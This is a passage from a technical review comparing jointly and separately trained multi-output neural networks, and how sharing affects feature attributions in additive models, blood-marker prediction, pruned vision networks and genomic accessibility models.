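Ordinary neural additive models become slow with more than about 1,000 inputs, so *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer that learns which inputs get a curve. All outputs share the selected curves and differ only in the weights they put on them. So, as with the multi-task lasso, an input selected for one output can get a small stray weight on another.

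Some effects also persist. A heatwave may raise deaths for several days, and a cold spell for weeks. In *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models*, Helmersson, Pandey and colleagues (2026) replaced each curve with a surface f(x, ℓ), where x is the exposure and ℓ is the lag, the number of days or months since it occurred. The model adds up the surface's heights for recent exposures to make a prediction. The explanation is still exact, but the reader has to study a surface or its sum over all lags.

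Helmersson and colleagues built each surface from three subnetworks, an idea from the multi-task design, even though they predicted only one outcome. Replacing the three with a single network made the error in the summed effect 1.5 to 4.3 times as large in four simulations. Several subnetworks can help even when targets share nothing, so a fair test of joint training should also give each separate model several subnetworks. They also defined a version for several outcomes, with shared subnetworks and outcome-specific weights, but did not implement it. They expect sharing to help related outcomes but to let them differ only in those weights.

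### What additive models cannot express

An additive model has no way to represent an input whose effect depends on another input, except through the link function. An example from Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, is the function

min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

As x₁ increases, this function rises at a rate of 0.9 when x₁ is the smaller input and falls at a rate of 0.1 when x₁ is the larger. An additive model has to use one curve for x₁ in both cases. If the inputs are normally distributed with equal variance, the slope of the best curve averages 0.4.

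The accuracy gained by modelling inputs together varies by dataset. On the tree-cover data, Radenovic and colleagues reached 73.7% accuracy with single-input curves, 89.1% after adding curves for pairs of inputs, and 96.3% with triples. An unrestricted network reached 96.9%. On six other datasets, pairs were enough to match or nearly match the unrestricted networks. A heat map can show the effect of a pair, but the 54 inputs in the tree-cover data form 1,431 pairs, and Radenovic and colleagues considered triples too hard to visualise to be interpretable. Kishimoto and colleagues' method limits the number of pairs by selecting them during training.

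*Neural Additive Experts* (2026) combines several expert networks in a way that depends on the context, and a penalty on the variation between experts controls how far the model departs from additivity. In a simulation where the true function was additive, it recovered the same curves as an ordinary neural additive model. When the true function is not additive, a single curve per input no longer fully describes how that input affects the output.

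### When exact curves mislead about the target

A curve can describe a model's predictions exactly and still be wrong about causes. In the intensive-care model, the predicted risk of death fell when bilirubin, a waste product in the blood, rose above 50. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because such patients start to receive dialysis and other critical care. Raising a patient's bilirubin would not make them safer. Exact curves do make such oddities easy to spot. Another curve dropped sharply at an oxygen measurement of 332 because someone had filled in that value, the average, for patients without a measurement.

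Correlated inputs cause errors that are harder to see. Zhang and colleagues simulated a target that depends directly on x₁, x₅ and x₆, where x₅ is nearly equal to the square of x₃. A neural additive model that used those three inputs had an error of 0.528, and one that used x₃ instead of x₅ had an error of 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. Both models' curves show exactly how they compute their outputs, even though the second model uses an input that does not directly affect the target.

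Agarwal and colleagues randomly dropped whole curves during training to encourage the model to divide credit among correlated inputs. As with the elastic net, the explanation of one target can then credit an input that drives a different target.

Joint training adds its own leakage when it penalises large weights. Suppose each input has one straight-line subnetwork, uᵢxᵢ, and output k multiplies it by wₖᵢ, so the slope of its curve is βₖᵢ = wₖᵢuᵢ. Let the penalty for input i be

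(λ/2)(uᵢ² + Σₖ wₖᵢ²)

For given slopes, the penalty is smallest when the two terms in brackets are equal, and it then becomes λ√(Σₖ βₖᵢ²). This is the square-root penalty of the multi-task lasso, so the same leakage occurs here. In the earlier example with correlated drivers, the graph for x₁ would correctly show that the second output uses x₁, although x₁ has no effect on the second target.

Comparing the joint model's curves with a separate model's would expose this error. Retraining from different random starting points would not, because the same penalty would lead every run to much the same curves. One could then delete the suspicious curve from the second output without affecting the first, but should refit the remaining curves, since training had adjusted them to work with the deleted one.

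Leakage between correlated inputs is not inevitable. Helmersson and colleagues simulated four exposures that affected an outcome and a fifth that was correlated with them but had no effect. The model's typical error for the fifth exposure was only about 1.2% in relative risk. The simulation had a single outcome, so it did not test sharing between outputs, and it covered only one pattern of correlation. For real data, Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several models that predict about equally well, because subject knowledge may be the only way to choose between x₃ and x₅.

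## Paired experiments on the same targets learned jointly and separately

With additive models, one can compare the curves of a joint model and a separate model to see what sharing changed. Ordinary networks have no such curves, so the nearest substitute is a paired experiment that trains both kinds of network on the same data and compares their attributions for the same output. Researchers have rarely done this, and most comparisons cover only accuracy and compute.

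*Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) compares joint and separate training on two tasks for simulated jet engines, diagnosing faults and estimating remaining life. The joint and separate networks had identical encoders, so a difference in encoder design could not explain the result. The separate networks scored slightly better, but the difference was not statistically detectable. Together they had 922,597 parameters, compared with 471,973 for the joint network.

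Other comparisons are not really paired. Steinbrinker, Hempel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining a Sex-Related Cardiovascular Risk Continuum*, trained one network to predict both age and sex from electrocardiograms. The network gave a random woman a higher probability of being female than a random man 93% of the time, compared with 94% for another group's model that predicted only sex. Attributions for sex concentrated around the end of the main spike in each heartbeat, where men's and women's recordings are known to differ. Without a sex-only model trained on the same recordings, it is unclear whether also predicting age changed these attributions.

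### One blood sample, three predictions

Biccari and colleagues compared explanations from one jointly trained network with those from three separately trained networks. Their data covered 15,931 people and 75 measurements, mostly metabolites, blood fats, signs of inflammation and standard clinical tests. The targets were age, sex and MetSCORE, an index of metabolic risk that combines several blood markers. The joint network had a nonlinear trunk, one head for age and MetSCORE, and another for sex. Each separate network had the same design but a single target. The test set was 15% of the sample, or about 2,390 people.

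| Output | Accuracy, joint | Accuracy, separate | Cosine similarity of importance | Rank correlation of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | R² 0.621 | R² 0.653 | 0.987 | 0.946 |
| Metabolic risk score | R² 0.812 | R² 0.817 | 0.995 | 0.900 |
| Sex | 94.9% correct | 95.0% correct | 0.974 | 0.864 |

Joint training increased the average error on age by about three months, from 6.10 years to 6.35. On sex, the difference was roughly three people. The joint network trained in 89 seconds, only slightly longer than each separate network took. A linear joint model reached an R² of only 0.561 for age and 0.728 for the risk score, so whether the model was linear or nonlinear mattered much more than whether training was joint or separate.

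Biccari and colleagues suggest that the lower accuracy on age may be desirable, because a trunk that also serves metabolic risk might estimate the condition of the body rather than chronological age. Later health records could test this. Steinbrinker and colleagues cite earlier work on electrocardiograms in which people whose age a model overestimated tended to have worse outcomes. The suggestion would have some support if the joint network's errors on age predicted illness better than the separate network's errors did. The experiment included no data on later illness, and the lower accuracy could also have arisen because the trunk had too little capacity for three targets.

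Blood chemistry also doesn't cause age or sex, so a good explanation of age can at most identify markers that change with age, rather than markers that only correlate with sex or metabolic risk. The leading inputs were plausible by this standard. For sex, they included red blood cell counts and creatinine, which reflects muscle mass. But plausibility is weak evidence about joint training, because the joint and separate networks could both rely on the same plausible proxy.

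### What the agreement figures measure

The two agreement measures compare lists of importance scores, with one score per input for each output. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists have the same proportions, and rank correlation is 1 when they rank the inputs in the same order. Plots of the individual SHAP values also show that the leading inputs push predictions in the same direction in the jointly and separately trained networks. This is reasonable evidence that joint training did not replace the main inputs with quite different ones.

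Cosine similarity can be high even when such lists differ, though, because importance is never negative and a few large entries dominate the result. Suppose one network gives one input an importance of 20 and ten others an importance of 1 each. Another network also gives the main input 20, but gives five of the others 0 and the remaining five 2 each. The cosine similarity is still 0.988, higher than the figures for age and sex in the experiment.

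Rank correlation gives every position equal weight, so agreement about many unimportant inputs can hide disagreement about the few that matter. Balfaqih and Arief (2026) saw this in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, where they trained six models to predict from 47 inputs whether medical supplies would travel by air. The models' full rankings had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98, a range that includes all of Biccari and colleagues' figures. These correlations mainly reflected agreement that most inputs hardly mattered, and any two models' top-five lists typically had only about three inputs in common.

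Joint training could affect which inputs rank as most important. In the joint brain-imaging model of *Deep multimodal saliency parcellation of cerebellar pathways* (2024), the explanations of motor and cognitive targets differed mainly in the most important bundles of nerve fibres. Biccari and colleagues attribute the imperfect rank correlations to minor inputs, but they do not report the overlap among the top few inputs, which would test that directly.

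The stability bound is too loose to explain the agreement, and the table provides little support for it. Sex has the lowest agreement on both measures, although its accuracy barely changed. Age lost the most accuracy but has the highest rank correlation. This pattern doesn't contradict the bound, because equally accurate models can make different predictions for the same person, but it does mean that a small loss of accuracy doesn't guarantee a small change in the explanation.

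A more direct test for leakage would compare different outputs. If sharing mixes the targets' explanations, the importance lists for age and metabolic risk should be more alike in the joint network than in the two separate ones. The reported figures compare only the joint and separate versions of the same output, and they leave some room for such a shift. The two lists for sex have a cosine of 0.974, so when both are scaled to a length of 1, their difference has a length of 0.23.

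The choice of inputs may also have hidden some leakage. Before training, Biccari and colleagues removed inputs that were highly correlated with others, favouring those more relevant to the outputs. This makes attributions easier to read, but it removes many of the close proxies through which one target's markers could appear in another target's explanation.

### Retraining as a yardstick

Two separate networks for the same target will also disagree somewhat if they start from different random weights. A rank correlation of 0.86 between a joint and a separate network is hard to interpret without knowing the size of that disagreement. If two separate networks also agreed at 0.86, joint training would have had no visible effect, whereas agreement at 0.99 would mean that joint training had changed the explanation. Biccari and colleagues report no such comparison, so the best available benchmarks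 come from other data.

*Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2021) retrained identical image networks with different random seeds, dropout rates or orders of training examples. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell from an explanation alone which of two networks it described. A consistency score of 100% means the classifier can only guess, and 0% means it is always right. The networks averaged about 33%, while support vector machines, an older method with much less randomness in training, reached 94%. The test is very strict, because the classifier could detect small differences between explanations even if the two networks ranked the inputs almost identically. It also provides little evidence about joint models, since for the chest X-rays the researchers kept only one of 14 possible findings to isolate the source of variation.

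Measures closer to Biccari and colleagues' show less disagreement. When Balfaqih and Arief retrained their freight models, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.92 for the linear model and 0.76 to 0.79 for two kinds of tree ensemble. In the brain-imaging model, importance lists for the same target had cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.96, apparently across networks trained on different parts of the data. Joint and separate networks in the blood experiment agreed about as well or better, which favours Biccari and colleagues' interpretation that sharing preserved the explanations. But the freight study divided the data anew for every run and explained a sample of only 100 shipments, both of which lower agreement. Biccari and colleagues used one fixed division, so their networks should agree more closely.

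The two kinds of network also had nearly the same design. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports that, across 24 datasets, models of the same type that made the same predictions agreed much more on SHAP values than models of different types did. Two similar networks would therefore be expected to agree closely, however many outputs they had. Comparing the nonlinear joint network with the linear one would have helped show how low agreement can fall on these data.

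Correlated inputs make retraining less predictable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. For two inputs, let μ be the average gap in importance across retrained models and σ the standard deviation of that gap. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, the chance that a retrained model reverses the usual order is

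Φ(−|μ| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average gap is as large as its standard deviation, the order reverses 16% of the time. A single joint network and a single separate one could thus disagree about which input matters more even if joint training had no effect at all. Their remedy is to average the attributions of at least 25 models, and to report a tie where two inputs remain indistinguishable.

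SHAP adds some randomness of its own. Biccari and colleagues used DeepExplainer, an approximation for neural networks, with a background of 100 people. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also used 100 background examples and recomputed explanations of the same model with a new background each time. For one type of network on a large credit dataset, the most important input changed in 43% of comparisons, although the numerical distance between explanations looked small. On two small datasets, the top input stayed the same about 96% of the time. These figures are for explanations of individual cases, computed with a different approximation, Kernel SHAP. An importance list is averaged over a whole test set, which should cancel much of this noise.

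At the reported speeds, training 25 joint networks and 25 sets of separate ones to provide the missing baseline would have taken less than two and a half hours on the laptop that Biccari and colleagues used. One could then compare explanations between two joint networks, between two sets of separate networks, and between a joint network and a separate set, using the same people and the same SHAP background throughout. If the explanations agree less in the mixed pairs than in the separate pairs, joint training has changed them.

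### Less noise or less signal

The joint network's attributions were smoother. For age, its SHAP values were slightly more concentrated than the separate network's. For the risk score, the separate network's SHAP values had heavier tails for some metabolites, meaning that extreme measurements received more extreme attributions. For sex, the separate network's attributions differed more sharply between high and low values of certain inputs. Biccari and colleagues interpret the smoothness as regularization, which keeps a model from fitting noise, and suggest that information from the other outputs dampens extreme attributions.

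The joint network's lower accuracy on age can explain part of the effect there. SHAP values add up to a prediction's difference from the average prediction, and less accurate predictions usually stay closer to that average. If both networks are well calibrated, the spread of their predictions is proportional to the square root of R², so the joint network's predictions of age should vary about 2.5% less. The same calculation gives only 0.3% for the risk score, which would not explain a clear difference in the tails.

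Regularization that removes noise should maintain or improve accuracy on new people. Accuracy fell for age, which suggests that the joint network lost some real signal. Accuracy hardly changed for the other two outputs, so the smoothness there could come from either removing noise or losing signal.

Training each kind of network several times would help to separate noise from a systematic effect of sharing. Suppose that, for one person with very high glucose, three separate networks attribute 2, 4 and 6 extra years of predicted age to glucose, an average of 4. If three joint networks all give 4, sharing has removed noise from training. If they all give 2, sharing has systematically weakened the effect of glucose. One network of each kind is not enough, because if the separate network gives 6 and the joint one gives 4, the 6 might be an accident of training or the typical value for separate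 networks. The training data should vary between runs too, since networks trained on the same people can all fit the same accidents of the sample.

A systematic difference does not show which average is right. One check is to compare prediction errors among people with extreme measurements. If the separate networks are more accurate for these people, their stronger attributions probably reflect something real. The risk score allows a better check because it is a weighted combination of blood markers, so part of the correct explanation is known. Comparing each network's attributions with the markers and weights in the score's formula would measure faithfulness to the target, which agreement between two networks does not measure.

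Repeating the joint training with the other targets' values shuffled among people, as Caruana did, would test whether the information in those targets makes the attributions smoother. If the attributions stay just as smooth, the cause is more likely to be general regularization of the shared trunk, and a weight penalty might have the same effect on a separate network.

The scale of the targets could also matter. Biccari and colleagues weighted the three losses equally and standardised the inputs, but they do not state whether they standardised the targets. If age was left in years, its final squared error would be about 69, more than 5,000 times the risk score's error of about 0.012. Age would then determine nearly all of what the trunk learned and when training stopped, and the risk score would be predicted from features learned for age. But age lost the most accuracy, which would be unexpected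 in that case, so the researchers probably did put the targets on a common scale. Their published code should show whether they did.

Steinbrinker and colleagues addressed the problem explicitly by using a relative error for age, but their formula divides by the predicted age. For a person aged 60, it therefore penalises a prediction of 50 about twice as much as a prediction of 70, which pushes the network towards overestimating age. A change made to balance two targets can thus alter the function that an attribution later describes.

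### Faithfulness scores in pruned vision models

Agreement between attributions is even harder to interpret for images. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that attributions rated watermarks about as important in networks trained on unaltered pictures as in networks for which the watermark was informative. Bright or high-contrast areas seemed to be rated important whatever the network had learned. A jointly trained network and a separately trained one could therefore have similar attribution maps but compute different things. The level of detail also matters. Watson and colleagues found pixel-level explanations to be unstable, but in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), correlations between attributions to whole image regions stayed stable across random seeds.

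An alternative is to test each explanation against its own network. Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues (2025) at the University of Groningen did this for multi-task vision networks in *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*. They tested whether pruning, which deletes connections or whole filters to shrink a network, makes explanations worse. Each of their three networks learned to predict two or all three of object type, depth and surface direction from pictures of rooms or streets.

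The researchers made the explanations with Grad-CAM, which combines the activity in a network's last convolutional layer with the output's sensitivity to that activity to produce a coarse map of important areas. Grad-CAM explains classes, but depth and direction are continuous, so they divided depth into five ranges and direction into eight, and explained each range as if it were a class.

To score a map, they split the image into small segments, removed the segments one after another from the most to the least important, and recorded what remained of the original output. The score is the area above the resulting curve, averaged over images:

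IROF = (1/N) Σₙ AOC[ F(Xₙ with l segments removed) / F(Xₙ) ]

Here N is the number of images, F is the network's output, l runs from zero to the total number of segments, and AOC is the area over the curve. A high score means the output dropped sharply early on, so the map had identified segments that the output depended on.

For depth, scores stayed stable until pruning had removed about 75% of the network. For surface direction, pruning had little effect up to 90%. Scores for object type were also largely stable, though they declined at around 90% for the two methods that delete whole filters or channels. The method that deletes single connections did not noticeably harm faithfulness. It also avoids deletions on which the tasks conflict. But each method was tested on a different combination of network, dataset and tasks, so the differences between methods may have other causes.

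Depth errors rose steeply with pruning, even over the range where the faithfulness score was stable. The score measures only how accurately a map describes the network, so it can remain stable while predictions get worse. It also cannot detect leakage between tasks. If a pruned trunk used another task's features to predict depth, a map that pointed to the corresponding areas would still score highly. The map may also change while the score remains stable, because the pruned network may rely on new areas that the new map correctly identifies.

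Demetriou and colleagues did not train separate networks for the same tasks, so their results do not show whether sharing a trunk made the explanations more or less faithful. Adding those networks would not fully answer the question, because the score also depends on how evenly a network spreads its evidence across the image. Suppose one segment of an image provides 60% of an output, another 20%, and two more 10% each. Removing them in that order leaves 40%, 20%, 10% and then nothing, an average drop of 82.5%. If each of the four segments provides 25%, the average drop is 62.5% in any order, so even a perfect explanation scores no higher. A joint network that spreads its evidence more evenly could therefore score lower than a separate one even if both explanations were equally correct.

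Removing segments in random order would provide a baseline for each network. In the first example, random removal gives an average drop of 62.5%, so the correct order gains 20 points over it. In the second, the correct order has no advantage. Balfaqih and Arief included a random baseline for their freight models. Replacing the five inputs that SHAP ranked highest with their averages changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for five random inputs. The models with different top-ranked inputs all passed this test, so the different rankings probably reflected real differences in what the models had learned.

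## Genomics and the signals of single cell types

Explanations of a model's outputs are easier to check in genomics than for blood samples or photographs of rooms, because biologists already know many of the short DNA patterns that make a region active in one kind of cell and not in another. They can compare a joint model's explanation of its output for each cell type with independent experiments.

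### Predicting which DNA is open

Nearly all of a person's cells contain the same DNA, but each type of cell uses different parts of it. Proteins called transcription factors bind to DNA where it is exposed, or accessible, and help switch genes on and off. Each factor recognises a motif, a pattern about 5 to 20 letters long. A motif has an effect only in cells that contain a matching factor, so the same sequence can be accessible in a kidney cell but not in a T cell.

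The laboratory method ATAC-seq measures accessibility with an enzyme that inserts markers into exposed DNA. More open regions receive more insertions. Models learn to predict a region's insertion count from its sequence, which is often about a thousand letters long. A joint model has one output for each cell type. These outputs are strongly correlated because all cells need certain genes, so many regions are open in every cell type.

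*Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways of explaining such models. In silico mutagenesis changes one DNA letter at a time and records how much the prediction changes, while gradient-based methods estimate the prediction's sensitivity to every letter at once. TF-MoDISco then groups high-scoring stretches that recur across many regions into motifs. Researchers can also insert a known motif into shuffled DNA to test whether it is enough to raise the prediction. Nagai and colleagues point out that a misleading explanation may come from a model that generalises poorly rather than from a faulty attribution method.

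### Accurate on average, weak where cell types differ

The clearest evidence that joint training can blur cell types comes from *Current genomic deep learning models display decreased performance in cell type-specific accessible regions* (Kathail, Shuai et al., 2024), which first examined Enformer, a leading model of the time with 5,313 outputs. Enformer's predictions had a median correlation of 0.76 with the measurements in regions that were open in more than 300 of its 684 accessibility datasets, but 0.10 in the most cell-type-specific regions. Repeat measurements agreed almost as well in those regions as elsewhere, so experimental noise could not explain the drop.

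Kathail and colleagues then trained smaller joint models, one for ten types of kidney cell and one for 25 types of immune cell. In regions open in every cell type, the average correlation was 0.69 for kidney and 0.68 for immune cells. In cell-type-specific regions, it was 0.39 and 0.30. More than half of the kidney gap arose because specific regions tend to be less open, which makes them harder to predict. In shared regions that were only as open as the specific ones, the kidney correlation was 0.50. The immune data did not have this difference in openness.

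Cell-type-specific regions matter out of proportion to their number. Those open only in T cells accounted for about 49 times as much of the inherited risk of asthma and eczema as expected from their share of genetic variants. Yet cell-type-specific regions made up less than 10% of the training data, so a model could predict them badly and still score well overall.

The joint models' predictions were also too similar across cell types. In specific regions, measured accessibility correlated weakly between cell types, but predicted accessibility correlated strongly. Again, the weak correlation was not due to noise, since measurements of the same cell type in different people had a median correlation of 0.72.

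Separate models did slightly worse over the whole genome but better in specific regions. They also made fewer false predictions of open regions, and their predictions differed more between cell types. Kathail and colleagues then tried joint models with two, four and eight times as many parameters. The extra capacity had little or no effect on overall accuracy but improved accuracy in specific regions, and the largest joint model roughly matched the separate models in most cases. They concluded that the separate models had done better mainly because they had more capacity for each cell type. If each separate model was the same size as the original joint model, the ten together had ten times its parameters, so the largest joint model still had fewer parameters than they did.

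A simple example shows why capacity could matter so much. Suppose a trunk for ten cell types has room for one more motif. One candidate reduces every cell type's loss by 1, for a total of 10. Another reduces the loss by 6 for stromal cells, which form supporting tissue, but for no others. The joint model would learn the shared motif because it lowers the total loss more, while a separate model for stromal cells would learn the stromal one. A wider trunk has room for both. Nagai and colleagues describe the same tendency to favor shared features and add that it is a particular problem for closely related cell types, because the features that distinguish them contribute little to the total loss.

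### What extra capacity does to the motifs

Kathail and colleagues also compared the models' explanations. They inserted each known motif into 1,000 shuffled sequences and averaged the change in predicted accessibility for each cell type. For two individual regions, they used in silico mutagenesis instead. The table gives their main examples.

| Motif | Original joint model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
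| SRF (kidney) | No activity in any cell type | Active only in stromal cells |
| SPI1 (immune) | Weak in all cell types | Active in myeloid cells |
| FOS/JUN family (immune) | Active in many cell types | More specific to CD8 T cells |
| TEAD-like, in one stromal region | Matters to stromal and other cells | Matters less outside stromal cells |
| SPIB-like, in one dendritic-cell region | Weak in dendritic and other cells | Strong, mainly in dendritic cells |

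The larger joint model was close to the separate models on SPI1 and on the last two motifs, and it partly recovered the role of SRF. Earlier experiments had linked SRF to stromal cells, SPI1 to myeloid cells (immune cells such as monocytes) and FOS/JUN to T cells, so the sharper explanations were also more faithful to the target. In the blood experiment, it was unclear whether the joint model's smoother attributions had lost noise or signal, but for SPI1, at least, smoothing had removed real signal.

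The TEAD-like motif is a clear case of leakage between outputs. The region was open only in stromal cells, but the original joint model predicted that it would be open in other kidney cells too, partly because of this motif. An attribution for one of those other cells correctly shows that the model used the motif, but a biologist who took this as evidence about the cell itself would look for a protein that has no such effect there. In the SRF case, the explanation leaves out a real driver because the model had not learned it, and no attribution method could have recovered it from that model.

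These are selected examples, and Kathail and colleagues note that some of the difference within the two regions may reflect the overall scale of each model's scores. They also compared the models more broadly by using TF-MoDISco to list the motifs behind the predictions for each cell type. For each pair of cell types, they divided the number of motifs on both lists by the number on either. The lists overlapped less for the separate models and the larger joint models, particularly in specific regions. Separate models might produce different lists partly because each has its own random starting point, but that cannot explain the result for the larger joint models, where all the cell types share one trunk.

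More capacity did not solve the whole problem. Even the separate models' predictions were more alike across cell types than the measurements were. This extra similarity cannot come from a shared trunk, since the separate models have none. It may arise because each model is trained on many of the same widely open regions, whose motifs are common and easy to learn, and also relies on those motifs in cell-type-specific regions. Near the gene *NR2F1*, neither the larger joint model nor the separate models correctly predicted how open a stromal region was.

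The new models also did not consistently improve predictions for genetic variants. Some people inherit two versions of a DNA letter, and ATAC-seq can show which copy is more accessible. A model predicts this by changing the letter and comparing the outputs, as in silico mutagenesis does, so the comparison directly tests whether letter-by-letter attributions are faithful to the target. Separate models showed no consistent advantage over the joint model, although the data came from only a few donors and could have missed a modest advantage. In another test, variants with large predicted effects were about equally enriched for inherited risk whether the predictions came from joint, larger joint or separate models. Enformer did better than all of them for asthma and eczema, despite its thousands of outputs.

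### When joint training helped immune cells

Chandra, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution*, reached the opposite conclusion about joint training. They studied 90 types of mouse immune cell from ten lineages (families of related cells). They trained one joint model on all 90 types and averaged its predictions within each lineage. They also trained a second joint model directly on the ten lineages, and ten separate models, one per lineage. Both joint models predicted accessibility better than the separate ones in 32,361 regions left out of training, whether the score compared lineages within a region or regions within a lineage.

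The study's most prominent figures come from a different comparison, between two joint models. For each cell type, the main model, bpAI-TAC, predicts the total number of insertions in a region and their distribution over its central 250 letters. The distribution is informative because a bound protein shields the DNA beneath it and leaves a footprint. Chandra and colleagues compared this model with AI-TAC, which has the same architecture but was trained only on the totals.

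| What the correlation measures | AI-TAC (totals only) | bpAI-TAC (totals and distributions) |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between two lineages | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Differences between two cell types | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Accessibility in regions open in a given cell type | 0.51 | 0.62 |

The improvement from 0.61 to 0.69 therefore shows the value of a second kind of output, but it is not a comparison of joint with separate training. The last row is also hard to compare with Kathail and colleagues' results, because the regions that Chandra and colleagues call cell-type-specific need only be open in the cell type in question and may be open in others too.

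The second output worked much like Caruana's extra targets, which supply information during training that the main target lacks. But in models that weighted the two errors separately, predictions of total accessibility got worse again once the distribution accounted for more than 60% of the loss. Grouping the letters into bins of 5, 10 or 20 also reduced accuracy, probably because wide bins can blur a footprint or merge two.

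To see what bpAI-TAC had learned, Chandra and colleagues chose 1,082 sequences that it predicted well and better than AI-TAC did. In these sequences, 23 groups of similar motifs, including patterns resembling RUNX, SPIB and REL, appeared significantly more often in bpAI-TAC's attributions than in AI-TAC's. When the researchers inserted the motifs into 4,000 shuffled sequences, AI-TAC also responded to them, though more weakly in many lineages. They concluded that bpAI-TAC had mainly learned better estimates of how much each motif matters in each context, which is a more modest result than the novel motifs described in the abstract. The choice of sequences also favoured bpAI-TAC, since a model that predicts a region better has probably recognised more of its motifs.

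The SPIB-like result resembles one from Kathail and colleagues, in whose immune data the original joint model gave this motif too little weight in dendritic cells. A larger joint model corrected the problem. In the mouse data, the second output increased the motif's effect in several lineages, including dendritic cells. A weak attribution in a joint model can therefore have more than one cause, and training a separate model is not the only remedy.

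The particular motifs are uncertain, though, because they changed between versions of the study. In an earlier preprint, Chandra, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported 36 enriched groups instead of 23. One of the three leading groups resembled REL, another resembled PTF1A and TFEB, and the third matched no known factor. Only the REL-like group is also among the leading groups in the published version, which used a different training objective. The study shows that joint training improved predictions for these cells, but not whether it improved the explanations of those predictions, because neither version compares the attributions of joint and separate models.

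### What could reconcile the two studies

Model capacity is the most plausible reason for the different results. When Chandra and colleagues cut the main part of their network from nine blocks of layers to four, accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the full network had more capacity than it needed. In Kathail and colleagues' study, larger joint models did better in specific regions, so the original ones were probably too small. In vision benchmarks, using a larger network could also change which targets helped each other. Varying the size of both joint and separate models on the mouse data would test this explanation, but nobody has done this yet.

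How closely the cell types are related also matters, but it cannot fully explain the disagreement because both studies included immune cells. Chandra and colleagues tested separate models only on lineages. Averaging the cell types within a lineage removes the differences between the most closely related types, which are the differences a joint model is most likely to blur. Separate models for each of the 90 types might have compared more favourably with the joint model, or they might have compared less favourably because each would have learned from noisier data.

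The choice of score can also favour joint or separate training. Kathail and colleagues measured how well a model ranks regions within one cell type, while Chandra and colleagues mainly measured how well it ranks cell types within one region. Suppose a region's true accessibility in three lineages is 1, 2 and 3. A joint model that makes the same error in all three might predict 2, 3 and 4, which gives a perfect correlation across lineages. Separate models with unrelated errors might predict 2.5, 2 and 2.5. Their squared errors add up to 2.5, less than the joint model's 3, but the correlation is zero. The choice of score may explain part of the joint models' advantage in the mouse data, but not all of it, because they also did better across regions within a lineage.

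Variation shared by all cell types can dominate a correlation computed across regions. If 90% of the variance in a cell type's accessibility is shared, a model that predicts the shared part perfectly and nothing else has a correlation of √0.9, or about 0.95. That model predicts no differences between cell types, and its explanations would be identical for all of them. Anyone using a joint model's explanation of one cell type should therefore check how well the model predicts differences between cell types, as well as its overall accuracy.

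Chandra and colleagues also trained only on sequences around open regions, while Kathail and colleagues' main models used nearly the whole genome. This difference probably matters less, because Kathail and colleagues tried five training sets, including some made up only of open regions, and separate models kept their advantage in specific regions with most of these sets.

The resolution of the data may have mattered more. A distribution over 250 letters contains much more information about where a protein binds than a single total does, which could make specific motifs easier to learn even with a shared trunk. But separate models can use the same information, so any gain from higher resolution is not necessarily due to sharing.

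### Larger models and fine-tuning

A larger joint model does not necessarily distinguish cell types better. In *CREsted* (Kempynck, De Winter and colleagues, 2026), Borzoi, a large joint model that covers many tissues and kinds of measurement, had trouble telling closely related types of neuron apart in the mouse cortex. After further training on cortical data, it did much better and its attributions revealed additional motifs, including one resembling LHX6 in a sequence known to be active in a rare type of neuron. A much smaller joint model trained only on 19 types of cortical cell performed about as well. Performance probably depends on the capacity available for the distinctions of interest, and a large model with thousands of outputs may use little of its capacity for any one group of cells.

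The training procedure also affected performance. Models built with gReLU, another software package, were no more accurate on the cortical data with 22 million parameters than with 6 million. The CREsted model was significantly better than both. CREsted's loss scores the pattern of accessibility across cell types as well as the size of each error. Kempynck and colleagues recommend training first on all open regions and then on cell-type-specific ones. Training only on the specific regions gave worse results, which suggests that the shared features are a useful starting point.

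They compared this approach with separate models on eight human cell lines. In regions specific to one line, the joint model had a statistically clear advantage only after the second step. Over all open regions, its advantage disappeared after that step. These results fit the idea that joint training helps with shared features and that specific ones need extra attention. However, the separate models also had a different design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing.

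Those separate models were built with ChromBPNet, which trains one network per cell type. According to the 2025 preprint of the mouse study, this is meant to avoid "motif leakage", in which one cell type's motifs appear in another's explanation. Training separate models for many cell types is now practical. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026) used the method for 203 cell types from developing human tissue and kept 945 models, five for each of 189 types. The median correlation between their predictions and measured accessibility was 0.78 in held-out open regions. The researchers then grouped the motifs across cell types, which let them compare the types without a joint model. Chandra and colleagues preferred a joint model partly because differences between two separately trained models may come from the training runs rather than the cells.

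These separate models can still share a component. The enzyme in ATAC-seq prefers certain sequences, which distorts where the insertions fall, so each ChromBPNet model includes a small network that predicts this bias. In *ChromBPNet* (2024), the model for microglia, the brain's immune cells, used a bias network trained on neurons. Sharing it is safe because the bias comes from the enzyme, not the cell. Chandra and colleagues suggest that a joint model can achieve a similar separation through its heads. The head for the distribution of insertions can use the enzyme's preferred sequences, while the head for total accessibility does not rely on them.

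### Sharing across kinds of measurement

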